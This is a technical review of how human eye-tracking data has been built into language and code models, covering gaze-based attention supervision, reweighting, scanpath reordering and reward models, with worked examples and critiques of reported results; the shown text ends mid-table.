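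Barrett and colleagues report the improvement as significant (p < 0.01), but they tested only one seed, so the result doesn't account for the variation between runs that led them to do ten. The gaze network also had more room for tuning. They searched 75 combinations of three learning rates, five values of λ and five settings of the coin, but λ and the coin have no effect in a network without a gaze loss. A version that used word frequency instead of gaze went through the same search and achieved about half the gain.

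### One row from each of BERT's heads

Three years later McGuire and Tomuro tried the same idea on BERT. They first had to choose which of the model's many attention weights to match to a reader's gaze. BERT adds a special classification token to the start of every text, and researchers usually classify the text from that token's final hidden state. The token's row in an attention table lists how much weight it gives to every other token, so McGuire and Tomuro used that row as the model's counterpart to human gaze. They averaged the row across the 12 heads in the last layer to get one list of weights.

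In place of squared error they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is 0 when the two are the same:

KL(human ‖ model) = Σᵢ humanᵢ · ln(humanᵢ / modelᵢ)

Natural logarithms give the result in units called nats. Take the four words from the earlier example, which a reader looked at for 0, 180, 240 and 310 milliseconds, and suppose the model puts 70 per cent of its attention on the word the reader skipped. The human weights below are the ones that McGuire and Tomuro's conversion produces, to three decimals:

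| Viewing time | Human weight | Model weight | Term in the sum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0.130 | 0.70 | −0.22 | +0.57 |
| 180 ms | 0.233 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.13 |
| 240 ms | 0.283 | 0.10 | 0.29 | −0.18 |
| 310 ms | 0.354 | 0.10 | 0.45 | −0.25 |

The terms add up to 0.72 nats. The last column shows the gradient, which is how the loss changes when a word's attention score rises slightly. For a single softmax, it equals the model's weight minus the human weight. Training moves each score against its gradient, so the skipped word's score falls and the other three rise, with the largest rise for the word viewed longest. With 12 heads, the penalty applies to their average, so individual heads can differ from human gaze as long as the average matches it.

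The loss is less sensible than this example suggests. If the model gave every word a weight of 0.25, regardless of gaze, the divergence would drop from 0.72 to 0.06. If it put 97 per cent of its attention on the word the reader looked at longest and 1 per cent on each of the others, the divergence would be 1.66, more than twice the penalty for concentrating on a word the reader never looked at. KL divergence in this direction heavily penalizes giving too little attention to any word with a substantial human weight, and McGuire and Tomuro's softmax gives every word a substantial weight.

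McGuire and Tomuro trained a model to name the relation between two marked items in a phrase, such as a person and their employer or birthplace, from 11 options. The phrases came from ZuCo sentences, so the model trained on gaze for the same texts it was classifying. They therefore didn't need the coin flip and added the divergence to the classification loss for every phrase. They did not try different weights for the divergence.

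In McGuire and Tomuro's experiment, average accuracy over four runs was 0.88 without gaze and 0.87 with it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The test set contained only 57 phrases, so each phrase accounts for 1.75 percentage points of accuracy, and the standard error of a single result is about four points. The experiment could not have detected a gain as small as the average of 1.75 F1 points that Barrett and colleagues had found. It rules out a large benefit on this task but provides little evidence about a small one.

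McGuire and Tomuro also looked at which phrases each model got wrong, and argue that supervised models often correct the baseline's errors. But the model trained on gaze alone corrected only 7 per cent of the baseline's mistakes, and it got wrong 2 per cent of the phrases that the baseline had right. The baseline made about seven mistakes and gave about 50 correct answers per run, so the gaze-only model gained about half a phrase and lost about one.

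The penalty did pull the supervised attention weights towards gaze, but the answers hardly changed, possibly because of BERT's design. For a text of 30 tokens, the penalty applies to the average of only 12 of the 4,320 rows of attention weights, and the other layers can still combine information as before. By contrast, in Barrett and colleagues' LSTM, the words could affect the label only through the weighted average.

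### Predicting gaze as a side task

Researchers used gaze as a training signal before they applied it to attention. In this earlier, looser approach, the network learns its main task while also learning to predict, from its hidden states, how long people looked at each word. Researchers hope that hidden states that predict gaze well will also help with the main task. Attention supervision is a special case in which the network also uses its gaze predictions as attention weights.

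Klerke, Goldberg and Søgaard (2016), in *Improving sentence compression by learning to predict gaze*, trained a network to shorten sentences by marking each word "keep" or "delete", and also to predict gaze. Readers tend to go back over text that is hard to fit together, and Klerke and colleagues hoped that learning to predict such difficulty would help the network recognise where phrases begin and end. From the Dundee eye-tracking corpus, they took the time each reader spent on a word when first reading it and the time spent on it after returning. They sorted each measure into six classes relative to that reader's average, and kept the readers' data separate.

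The network had three LSTM layers. In the "multitask" version, the top layer predicted both gaze and deletions. In the "cascaded" version the bottom layer predicted gaze, and mistakes in predicting it adjusted that layer only. All versions, including the baseline, also learned to label words with grammatical categories. The scores are F1 on a scale of 100, and I have averaged the three annotators of the broadcast news set:

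| Version | Ziff-Davis (32 test sentences) | Broadcast news (412) | Google headlines (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no gaze | 56.7 | 73.9 | 79.8 |
| Multitask, first reading | 64.2 | 74.5 | 80.3 |
| Multitask, rereading | 70.3 | 73.5 | 80.2 |
| Cascaded, first reading | 67.3 | 75.7 | 81.0 |
| Cascaded, rereading | 74.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 |

The 17.5-point gain on Ziff-Davis is the most striking result but the least reliable, because it rests on only 32 sentences. Scarce training data can't explain it, since the broadcast set had even fewer training sentences (880 against 1,000) and gained at most two points. The cascaded version also moved the grammar task from the top layer to the bottom one, and Klerke and colleagues give no result for a network with this change but without gaze, so the effect of gaze can't be isolated. The multitask version allows a cleaner comparison with the baseline.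 In that version, gaze changed results on the two larger test sets by between −0.4 and +0.6 points.

There was more reason to expect a benefit in question answering. Ordinary reading times reflect effort more than importance, but someone looking for an answer should spend longer on the part of the text that contains it. In *Bridging Information-Seeking Human Gaze and Machine Reading Comprehension*, Malmaud, Levy and Berzak (2020) recorded the eye movements of 269 people reading *Guardian* articles, one paragraph and one multiple-choice question at a time. In half of the experiment, readers saw the question first. Readers who knew the question spent more time on words inside the passage needed to answer it than on words outside. Readers who didn't know it spent slightly less time there.

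Malmaud and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to answer the same questions. An added layer takes the final hidden state of each word and predicts the share of reading time that the word received. The loss for this prediction is a cross-entropy, which differs from the KL divergence only by a constant, so the gradients on the predictions are those in the table above. A parameter α divides the total between the two tasks:

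L = (1 − α) L_QA + α L_gaze

Malmaud and colleagues treat gaze as a behaviour for the network to imitate and leave the attention weights unconstrained. They do not claim that gaze corresponds to anything inside the network.

They compared six training targets, using a smaller (Base) and a larger (Large) RoBERTa. One pair of models was new to multiple-choice questions, and the other had already trained on a large set of English exams from Chinese schools. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over three runs, where guessing would score 25:

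| What the side task predicts | Base, new | Large, new | Base, exam-trained | Large, exam-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No side task | 48.9 | 62.9 | 68.3 | 85.9 |
| Similarity of each word to the question, calculated by RoBERTa | 54.7 | 78.9 | 72.3 | 87.3 |
| Dundee readers' gaze on unrelated articles | 55.9 | 78.2 | 72.5 | 86.6 |
| Gaze of readers who didn't know the question | 54.7 | 80.2 | 71.5 | 87.0 |
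| The relevant stretch of text, marked by hand | 54.7 | 80.7 | 70.1 | 86.5 |
| Gaze of readers who knew the question | 57.1 | 80.5 | 73.1 | 88.0 |

Gaze from readers who knew the question added between 2 and 18 points compared with no side task. Nearly all of the largest gain is also available without an eye-tracker. RoBERTa's own similarity scores raised the large untrained model from 62.9 to 78.9, and the result with human gaze was only 1.6 points higher. The advantage of this gaze over the best alternative in each column ranges from −0.2 to +1.2 points, and Malmaud and colleagues say that none of these differences is statistically significant. They point instead to the consistency of the pattern, which is a fair but limited argument, since their gaze target came first in three columns and second in the fourth.

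The low scores without a side task may be due to failed training runs. Large networks sometimes learn nothing when researchers fine-tune them on a few hundred examples, and two runs at 82 per cent plus one at the level of guessing would average 63. For the models with a side task, Malmaud and colleagues tried six values of α and kept whichever did best on a separate set of questions, so a failed run was less likely to end up in the averages for those models. This is a guess, since they report only averages, but it would explain why such different targets all seem to help by a similar amount.

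Gaze on unrelated newspaper articles did about as well as gaze on the test's own paragraphs from readers who didn't know the question. This supports Barrett and colleagues' use of recordings from elsewhere. Recording people on the task's own texts seems worthwhile only if they are doing the same task as the network, and even then the benefit was too small to establish with this much data. The benefit also didn't carry over to other questions. When Malmaud and colleagues tested the exam-trained models on more exam questions, gaze added 0.1 points.

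### The loss since 2024

All of these networks are small and old by current standards, and more recent work on ordinary text has been discouraging. *From Human Reading to NLM Understanding* (Dini, Domenichelli and colleagues, 2025) repeats the side-task experiment on a wider scale. The researchers used the smaller RoBERTa and trained a separate model for each of 12 GECO readers to predict five reading measures for every word. One version learned gaze first and then the main task, while another alternated between the two, much as Barrett and colleagues had done. The ten main tasks were nine from GLUE, a standard set of language tests, and one in which the model predicts how complex people find a sentence.

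The average score was 0.83 without gaze, 0.82 when gaze training came first and 0.81 when gaze and task training alternated. The only improvement on any task in either gaze version was 0.01, in judging how similar two sentences are. Sentence complexity scores were 0.91 without gaze and 0.90 and 0.91 with it, although a benefit seemed most likely there because reading times reflect difficulty. The largest drops were in judging whether a sentence is grammatical, from 0.60 to 0.56 and 0.53, and in deciding whether one sentence follows from another, from 0.77 to 0.70 and 0.75. That last task has one of GLUE's smaller training sets, so gaze should have helped there if its value is in making up for scarce data. Dini and colleagues emphasise that the model kept most of its performance while its attention moved closer to the readers'.

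Other researchers combine gaze directly with the transformer's self-attention, for instance by multiplying attention scores by human-like weights. The review *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025) describes growing interest in this approach. The matching loss has spread mostly to images and code. *ChartGaze* (Salamatian, Abaskohi and colleagues, 2025) used a squared-error version to improve answers about charts by up to 2.56 percentage points. *GazeAct* (2026) applies the KL version to robots that follow spoken or written instructions, and it also needs no gaze data after training.

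For code, *EyeLayer* (2026) includes loss terms that pull predicted attention towards programmers' fixations, along with one that penalises nearly uniform attention. Su and McMillan, who use the loss chiefly to predict gaze, average the later heads in the last layer of their 350-million-parameter model and apply two penalties. The first is squared error. The second depends on the correlation ρ between the model's values and the human ones:

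L_corr = 1 − (ρ + 1)/2

The correlation penalty is 0 when the model's attention and human gaze rise and fall together perfectly, and 1 when they are exact opposites. Squared error trains the model to match the size of each word's share, while the correlation penalty trains it to rank the words in the right order and space them correctly. Adding the correlation penalty raised the correlation with human gaze from 0.33 to 0.45 on Wallace and colleagues' recordings, and from 0.13 to 0.25 on recordings of programmers looking for bugs.

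A gaze penalty can be so much smaller than the main loss that it barely affects training. McGuire and Tomuro did not address this problem, but Su and McMillan rescaled both of their penalties to the size of the language-modelling loss and then multiplied each by five. They also froze the model's lower layers to save memory for larger batches, because correlation is unreliable when a batch contains only a few examples. Even so, the batches held only four or eight examples.

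## How can gaze be multiplied into a language model's attention?

Attention supervision can change a network's attention weights without changing its answers, as McGuire and Tomuro found with BERT. Gaze reweighting is more direct, because the network uses gaze values to calculate its attention weights. Sood and colleagues built two such networks in 2020, using the saliency model they had trained on E-Z Reader and human recordings. One paraphrases questions from Quora, and the other shortens news sentences by deleting words.

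### One list of saliencies for every output word

In the paraphrasing network, an encoder reads the question and produces a hidden state for each word, and a decoder then writes the paraphrase one word at a time. Before writing each word, the decoder compares its current state with every encoder state to compute new attention weights.

Let hᵢ be the decoder's state at output step *i* and sⱼ the encoder's state for input word *j*. The score is

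scoreᵢⱼ = uⱼ · (hᵢᵀ Wₐ sⱼ)

The part in brackets is an ordinary attention score, in which Wₐ is a matrix of learned parameters. The new part is uⱼ, the share of reading time that the saliency model predicts for word *j*. For sentence compression, Sood and colleagues used a different ordinary score and multiplied it in the same way:

scoreᵢⱼ = uⱼ · (vₐᵀ tanh(Wₐ[hᵢ; sⱼ]))

Here the network joins the two states end to end and multiplies the result by Wₐ. The tanh function maps each resulting number to a value between −1 and 1, and a learned vector vₐ combines these values into a single score. Both networks then apply softmax to the scores across the input words.

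The saliency model receives only the input sentence, so its saliencies multiply the attention scores by the same numbers at every output step. Ordinary attention, by contrast, can focus on one word of the question while the model writes the start of the paraphrase and on another while it writes the end.

### Before or after softmax

Multiplying a score by gaze doesn't always give more attention to the words people looked at longer. Take three words with invented scores of 2, 1 and −1, and suppose a reader gave them 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the viewing time:

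| Share of viewing time | Score | Weight without gaze | Gaze multiplied in before softmax | Gaze multiplied in after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | −1 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Multiplying before softmax turns the scores into 1, 0.3 and −0.2. The word the reader looked at for the shortest time gets more than four times its original weight, and the word the reader looked at longest loses some of its weight.

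Most of this flattening comes from the size of the multipliers. Softmax depends on the differences between scores, and multiplying by numbers below 1 shrinks those differences. If the reader had looked at all three words equally, each multiplier would be 1/3 and the weights would be 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18. The reader's preference for the first word raises its weight from 0.48 to 0.56. But because the saliencies add up to 1, they tend to get smaller as sentences get longer. In a 20-word sentence they average 0.05, which reduces a score of 2 to 0.1 and makes the weights almost equal.

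Negative scores cause a separate problem, because the longer a reader looks at a word with a negative score, the less attention it gets. If the reader had skipped the third word, its score would have been 0 instead of −0.2.

Ordinary softmax gives the same weights if every score rises by the same amount, so scores of 5, 4 and 2 also produce weights of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. But multiplying these scores by gaze changes the weights to 0.72, 0.20 and 0.09, which are quite different from those in the table. The effect of gaze therefore depends on a constant added to every score, which makes no difference in ordinary attention.

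Multiplying the attention weights by saliency after softmax, then rescaling them to sum to 1, avoids these problems. Each weight changes in proportion to gaze, and a skipped word gets a weight of zero. Adding the logarithm of the saliency u to the score before softmax gives the same result, since exp(score + ln u) = u · exp(score).

### What training does to the saliencies

Sood and colleagues' networks could learn to compensate because they trained with the multiplication in place. Larger values in Wₐ can offset small multipliers, at least for sentences of typical length, and a network that produces mostly positive scores avoids the reversal.

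Training also changes the saliencies themselves. Writing *r* for the ordinary score and *z* for its product with the saliency, the effect of a saliency on the task's loss is

∂L/∂uⱼ = Σᵢ (∂L/∂zᵢⱼ) · rᵢⱼ

When more attention to a word would improve the paraphrase, training raises the word's saliency if its ordinary score is positive and lowers it if the score is negative. Training passes the error back through this formula to update the saliency model's parameters, which also changes its predictions for other sentences.

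At this stage nothing in the loss compares the saliencies with human gaze. Barrett and colleagues used the eye-tracking corpus throughout training, but here the recordings supply only the starting values. Sood and colleagues consider this an advantage because it adapts the saliencies to tasks for which nobody has recorded gaze. In their paraphrasing example, the saliencies concentrated on fewer words over 11 passes through the training data, settling mainly on "travel", which the correct paraphrase replaces with "visit". In the compression example, they stayed spread over the whole sentence. A word's final saliency is therefore better described as its usefulness for the task than as a prediction of how long people would look at it.

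### Most of the improvement came without gaze

Sood and colleagues scored the paraphrases with BLEU-4, which measures how many sequences of up to four words an output shares with a reference answer. They scored the shortened sentences with F1. Both scores go up to 100.

| Network | Paraphrasing, 50,000 training examples | Paraphrasing, 100,000 | Sentence compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | 7.11 | 8.91 | 81.3 |
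| Best earlier system in the comparison | 16.5 | 17.9 | 85.1 |
| Sood and colleagues' network without gaze | 24.62 | 27.81 | 83.4 |
| The same network with saliencies | 26.24 | 28.82 | 85.0 |

The full model beat the earlier paraphrasing system by almost 11 points, but the network without gaze already beat it by almost 10. Adding the saliency model gained 1.0 point with 100,000 training examples and 1.6 with 50,000. This is consistent with gaze helping more when data is scarce, though two training sizes can't establish a trend. In sentence compression, gaze added 1.6 points and brought the network level with a system that used a language model trained on syntax. Sood and colleagues report that the full model's advantage over its reduced versions was statistically significant on both tasks.

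One of the four NeurIPS reviewers of Sood and colleagues' paper was still not convinced that gaze explained the gains. The saliency model raises the number of parameters from 69 to 79 million for paraphrasing and from 129 to 178 million for compression, and larger networks often do better. It had also trained on hundreds of thousands of news articles that the network without gaze never saw. The reviewer added that a gain of one BLEU point on a single dataset might mean nothing, and that a 2019 system would have been a fairer comparison than the 2018 one. The objection about size is the easiest to test, and Sood and colleagues did run the version needed to test it, a saliency model of the same size with random starting values.

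Another reviewer objected to the claim in Sood and colleagues' draft that nobody had yet supervised attention in language networks by integrating predictions of human gaze into the attention layers. The reviewer called this false because Barrett and colleagues had already trained attention on gaze. The conference accepted the paper but asked Sood and colleagues to describe the earlier work properly. The published version makes a narrower claim about combining a cognitive model of reading with a learned one.

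The reviewer was right that the claim was too broad, but Long, Lu and colleagues had already built a closer precedent, an attention layer based on predicted reading times.

### The same multiplication inside BERT

Pre-trained transformers are harder to modify in this way because their attention already works. Dong, Goldstein and Yang (2022), in *GazBy*, tried it on two BERT-based search systems, which had to sort 1,000 passages by relevance for each query. The first system, MonoBERT, reads the query and a passage as one text and judges relevance from the final hidden state of BERT's classification token.

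A small network, trained on about 6,000 sentences from GECO and ZuCo, predicts a gaze value between 0 and 1 for each token. GazBy multiplies each token's key vector by this value:

softmax(Q(K ⊙ G)ᵀ / √dₖ) V

G holds the gaze values, each repeated along the length of a key, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Scaling a key by 0.3 also scales its product with every query by 0.3, so this is the same operation Sood and colleagues used and has the same problem with negative scores.

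Dong and colleagues tested three places for the multiplication. The scores are nDCG@10, which is 1 when the ten highest-ranked passages are the best available in the best order:

| System | 2019 test (43 queries) | 2020 test (54 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, a keyword formula | 0.506 | 0.480 |
| MonoBERT | 0.703 | 0.701 |
| MonoBERT, gaze in the last layer | 0.717 | 0.696 |
| MonoBERT, gaze in all 24 layers | 0.050 | 0.028 |
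| MonoBERT, gaze multiplied into the input embeddings | 0.048 | 0.031 |

Multiplying gaze into attention made little difference in the last layer, but in any other layer it left the system performing far worse than a keyword formula from before the era of neural networks.

The second system, ColBERT, encodes the query and the passage separately. It finds the most similar passage word for each query word and adds up these similarities. Multiplying the similarities by gaze changed the score from 0.713 to 0.698 on the 2019 queries and from 0.698 to 0.704 on the 2020 ones. Weighting by how rare each word is had a similarly small effect. Putting gaze into the last attention layer, rather than the similarities, reduced the scores to 0.579 and 0.484.

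Dong and colleagues used four measures of ranking quality on two sets of queries. In the 16 comparisons for the best version of each system, seven scores improved, seven got worse and two stayed the same. They call the better results encouraging, but this split is what one would expect if gaze had no effect.

Dong and colleagues conclude that gaze has to enter where the query and the passage interact. This fits ColBERT but not MonoBERT, where the two interact in all 24 layers and applying gaze in all 24 severely hurt performance. A simpler explanation is that the multiplication damages attention that BERT has already learned. Gaze values below 1 flatten the weights in every layer, and each layer then passes unfamiliar hidden states to the next. The MonoBERT versions were trained for four passes over only 4,000 examples, with a very low learning rate, which may have been too little to repair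 the damage. Applying gaze only in the last layer would leave much less to repair.

The failure at the input may have a more specific cause. Dong and colleagues trained their gaze predictor to give BERT's special tokens a value of zero, because readers never see those tokens. Multiplying the input embeddings by gaze therefore nearly erases the embedding of the classification token, which MonoBERT uses for its answer.

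Some later systems also add gaze to the attention of pre-trained models. In *Gaze-infused BERT*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) use a RoBERTa model to predict five gaze measures for each word. They combine these with the entropy weight method, which gives more influence to measures that vary more from word to word, and feed the result into BERT's self-attention. *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* specifies that the gaze representation goes into the key vectors, where Dong and colleagues also put it. Wang and colleagues report consistent improvements over their baselines on 15 datasets, so adding gaze to the keys doesn't have to hurt performance. They also found that not every attention layer or gaze measure accurately reflects the importance of words, which may be why they combined several measures.

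The same review describes a system for detecting false statements in generated text that multiplies BERT's token vectors by predicted reading times just before the final prediction layer. This is a less risky point for the multiplication because BERT has already finished its attention calculations, so the gaze values cannot disrupt them.

### Adding gaze to the scores

Adding a gaze value to each word's score before softmax avoids the problem with negative scores. Words with higher gaze values gain weight relative to the others, whatever their original scores. Choosing how large the added values should be is still difficult.

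Zhang and Hollenstein (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Features Masking Transformer Attention in Question-Answering Tasks*, tested this on BERT and ALBERT models that answer a question by picking out a stretch of text. ALBERT is a smaller version of BERT that uses the same parameters in every layer. In a pilot with ALBERT, they tried six scales for the gaze values, each a tenth of the one before. From the largest scale to the smallest, ALBERT answered 2.4%, 3.7%, 52.3%, 77.6%, 81.3% and 74.9% of the questions correctly.

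At the largest scale, gaze overwhelms what the model has learned about which words belong together. At the best-performing scale, a gaze value of 1 adds only about a thousandth to an attention score, which changes the attention weight by roughly 0.1 per cent. ALBERT without gaze averaged 81.6 per cent in the main experiment, so the best scale did no better than leaving gaze out. The drop to 74.9 per cent at the smallest scale is odd, because the model was then almost identical to one without gaze. Chance differences between training runs probably caused the drop, which would make the pilot a poor guide to the right scale.

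In the main experiment, Zhang and Hollenstein tried two gaze measures, each converted in three ways. These are the average percentages of correct answers over five runs, with the best of the gaze versions in the last column:

| Model and gaze | Without gaze | Best version with gaze |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, recorded gaze | 81.6 | 82.9 |
| BERT, recorded gaze | 77.9 | 78.7 |
| ALBERT, predicted gaze | 82.1 | 82.5 |
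| BERT, predicted gaze | 79.7 | 80.1 |

All four gains are small, and choosing the best of several versions after seeing the results would produce small gains even if gaze had no effect. The largest gain is about five more correct answers on a test set of about 410 questions. The standard deviation between runs was 1 to 2 points in every row.

Zhang and Hollenstein conclude that recorded gaze helps more than predicted gaze. The comparison is weak because the two kinds of gaze were tested on different texts and questions. For recorded gaze, they used passages from the older eye-tracking corpora with computer-generated questions. For predicted gaze, they used SQuAD, a large standard test. The recorded version also needed predicted values for the questions, because no one's gaze had been recorded on them.

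### Feeding the words in the order people read them

Gaze can also determine the order in which a network receives words and how often it receives each one. *Pre-Trained Language Models Augmented with Synthetic Scanpaths for Natural Language Understanding* (Deng, Prasse and colleagues, 2023) runs a sentence through BERT to get a hidden state for each token. It then rearranges these states to follow a scanpath and passes them to a small recurrent network, which processes them one at a time and classifies the sentence from its last state.

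For the reader of "The film was dreadful" in the first example, the recurrent network would receive the hidden states for "film", "dreadful", "dreadful", "film" and "dreadful", in that order. It would not receive the states for "The" and "was", although BERT has already mixed some of their information into the other states. When a reader returns to a word, its state is repeated in the sequence, which gives the word extra influence without any multiplication. The duration of each fixation has no effect.

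The scanpaths come from Eyettention, the predecessor of Eyettention II. Eyettention samples each fixation from a probability distribution, and training errors normally can't be backpropagated through a random choice. Deng and colleagues replaced the sampling step with a smooth approximation, so that training on a task also adjusts the scanpath generator. The scanpaths, like Sood and colleagues' saliencies, can then drift away from human reading.

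On 994 sentences with eye-tracking recordings from seven readers, BERT classified sentiment with an F1 of 82.9. Adding human scanpaths raised this to 85.8, and adding synthetic ones raised it to 85.4. The standard errors, between 1.2 and 2.3 points, are too large to show that the three scores differ, though Deng and colleagues take the results as evidence that synthetic scanpaths can replace human ones. Scanpaths from a generator never trained on human eye movements gave an F1 of 85.0, so the human recordings may contribute little to the gain. Each scanpath model also averaged its outputs over seven scanpaths per sentence, which can improve accuracy by itself.

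The larger test used eight tasks from GLUE. These are average scores:

| Training examples per task | BERT | With synthetic scanpaths | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 60.50 | 62.75 | +2.25 |
| 500 | 67.23 | 68.64 | +1.41 |
| 1,000 | 70.49 | 71.78 | +1.29 |
| All (2,500 to 392,000) | 78.54 | 78.51 | −0.03 |

The benefit shrank as training data grew and vanished with the full datasets, as expected if gaze compensates for scarce data. Even with 200 examples, six tasks improved but the score for judging sentence similarity fell by 4.5 points.

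With all the training data, scanpaths slightly improved results on four tasks but lowered the score by 3.7 points on CoLA, a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical. Without CoLA, the average would have risen by half a point. Deng and colleagues suggest that rearranging the words hides their original order, which is important for grammar. That makes sense, but it doesn't explain why scanpaths improved CoLA by 7.1 points with 200 examples and by 1.3 with 1,000. Perhaps, with few examples, a model gains more from extra emphasis on certain words than it loses from the jumbled order.

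### Which designs need gaze for new text

Multiplying, adding and reordering all need synthetic gaze for new text, and producing it takes time. GazBy's predictor has only about 300,000 parameters, compared with BERT's 345 million. Generating scanpaths is slower because the generator must choose each fixation before the next, which Deng and colleagues list as a limitation.

A 2024 follow-up, *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Language Models with Gaze Supervision*, offers a way to avoid this problem. According to *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models*, the model has two parallel modules, one with rearranged embeddings and one without, and training minimises the sum of their losses. The module without rearranged embeddings can then process new text by itself. As in attention supervision, gaze influences this module only through training, but the training adds no penalty on the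 attention weights.

Bondar, Reich and Jäger (2025), in *AlEYEgnment*, use gaze when training a model on human preferences rather than in the attention calculation. They report gains on CoLA, the task on which reordering lowered scores most.

*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. It starts from GazeReward, which predicts reading times for the prompt and the answer and converts them into vectors of the same length as the token embeddings. GazeReward then either adds these vectors to the embeddings or attaches them as a separate sequence. Both options require predicting gaze for every new answer.

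Their own change addresses a fact about reading that a gaze vector leaves out. Readers take in some information from around the word they fixate, from three or four letters to the left and 14 or 15 to the right. Lee and colleagues therefore spread each token's total reading time over its neighbours. The share that token *j* passes to token *i* is proportional to

exp(−(i − j)² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how far the time spreads and has separate values for the left and the right. The model learns both during training. A final rescaling ensures that the total reading time stays the same.

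Lee and colleagues tested this on OASST1, a collection of rated chatbot conversations, using two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. These are average accuracies over six runs, with standard deviations:

| How gaze enters, and model | Ordinary reading times | Spread reading times |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sequence, Llama 3 Instruct | 68.4 ± 3.9 | 74.7 ± 1.6 |
| Separate sequence, Llama 3 | 69.2 ± 4.9 | 74.8 ± 1.3 |
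| Added to embeddings, Llama 3 Instruct | 70.3 ± 1.3 | 71.9 ± 1.2 |
| Added to embeddings, Llama 3 | 69.3 ± 0.8 | 71.2 ± 1.2 |

The gains of about six points with a separate sequence are the largest of any recent design here. In those two rows, the ordinary version's results varied a lot from run to run, so spreading the times may have helped mainly by making training more reliable.

In all four settings, the learned spread was on average wider on the right than on the left, which Lee and colleagues compare to human vision, but the values differed widely between runs. In the best-performing setting, the spread averaged 0.80 on the left and 3.47 on the right. With these values, a token in the middle of a text keeps only about 19 per cent of its own reading time and passes 72 per cent to the tokens after it. After this blurring, the gaze signal only loosely indicates which word a reader would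 look at, but a smooth signal may be easier for the model to use.

This experiment compares only versions that use gaze. Measuring how much of the 74.8 per cent is due to gaze would require a baseline reward model trained on the text alone.

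## How have programmers' eye movements been built into code models?

Researchers first used programmers' gaze in code summarisation in 2014, before neural networks became the dominant method. In *Improving Automated Source Code Summarization via an Eye-Tracking Study of Programmers*, Paige Rodeghero and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten professional programmers as they read Java methods and wrote a short summary of each. The programmers looked most at the signature, the line that gives a method's name, its inputs and the type of its result. The researchers then took a program that describes a method by picking out keywords, and gave words in the signature more weight than words in calls to other methods. Su and McMillan note that these weights were set by hand. The study also introduced the measure that Su and McMillan later predicted, each word's share of the total gaze time.

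A hand-set rule of this kind applies to any Java method, including those with no eye-tracking recordings. But it uses little of the recorded data. It gives every word in a signature the same boost, regardless of the order in which people read them.

### Predicted gaze as a multiplier

In *Towards Modeling Human Attention from Eye Movements for Neural Source Code Summarization*, Bansal, Sharif and McMillan (2023) gave a neural summariser a separate gaze value for every word. They trained the gaze predictor, which Su and McMillan later retested, on 130 readings by nine programmers from Rodeghero's study. Its predictions correlated at about 0.35 with the recorded shares of gaze time for methods and programmers outside the training data.

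The summariser processes a method as a sequence of syntax-tree nodes, and the predictor supplies a value for each node. Many of these nodes stand for structure, such as "block" or "expression", and never appear on the screen, so programmers could not have looked at them. The predictor has to infer their values from neighbouring nodes that people did see.

Bansal and colleagues rescale the values so that they average 1 within each method, and multiply each node's embedding by its value. A value of 1.3 makes the embedding 30 per cent larger, and 0.7 makes it 30 per cent smaller. Unlike Sood and colleagues' saliencies, these multipliers don't get smaller as the text gets longer. A small recurrent network then reads the rescaled embeddings and passes its final state to the layer that chooses the next word of the summary.

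They tested this on 190,000 Java methods, the longest tenth of a larger collection. They removed the six projects containing code the programmers had read, and kept each remaining project entirely in either the training or the test data. They gave the baseline as many extra connections to its output layer as the version with gaze, so that version had no size advantage there. METEOR, one of the three measures below, resembles BLEU but also gives credit for synonyms and related word forms. USE compares the meanings of two sentences.

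| Multipliers | BLEU | METEOR | USE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.87 | 33.86 | 50.21 |
| Predicted gaze | 19.11 | 34.30 | 50.69 |
| Random numbers, average of five sets | 18.41 | 33.62 | 50.12 |
| Random numbers, best of five sets | 18.48 | 33.79 | 50.41 |

The gains are about 1 per cent, and Bansal and colleagues say that people reading the summaries might not notice them. They are statistically significant for METEOR and USE, but the test doesn't account for variation between training runs. The five sets of random multipliers give some idea of that variation. Their METEOR scores range from 33.43 to 33.79, so they differ by up to 0.36 points, which is only slightly less than the 0.44-point gain from predicted gaze.

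### Jumps between nodes

*EyeTrans* uses the order in which programmers looked at parts of the code, not how long they looked. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that when a programmer's eyes jump from one part of a method to another, the programmer may be combining information from the two. The most common jump in their recordings was from a method declaration to a variable declaration (2,593 times), followed by the reverse (2,533 times). Programmers also looked back and forth between conditions and loop bodies.

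The network receives the nodes of the syntax tree, and each node starts with two embeddings. The semantic embedding E represents the node's type, such as "variable" or "integer". The position embedding H represents the node's height in the tree. An ordinary transformer would add the two embeddings and use the sum as its input.

Each jump gets an embedding of its own, P, which depends only on when the jump occurred. The fifth jump has the same embedding in every method and for every programmer, whichever nodes it connects. For each node, Zhang and colleagues add up the embeddings of all the jumps that start there and, separately, of all the jumps that end there. The node's final embedding is

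E ⊙ (1 + ReLU(Σ P of jumps from the node)) + H ⊙ (1 + ReLU(Σ P of jumps to the node))

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Zhang and colleagues introduce the jumps as a third embedding component, as if the network simply added them, but the formula uses them as multipliers. The "1 +" preserves the original embedding, and the jumps enlarge some of its entries.

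Take a single jump from a method declaration to a variable declaration, with invented embeddings of two numbers each. Suppose the jump's embedding is (0.8, −0.5). ReLU turns this into (0.8, 0), and adding 1 gives the multipliers (1.8, 1). They apply to the semantic embedding of the node where the jump starts and to the position embedding of the node where it ends:

| Node | Semantic embedding | Position embedding | Total without gaze | Total with gaze |
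|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method declaration (start) | (0.5, −0.2) | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.6, 0.1) | (1.0, 0.1) |
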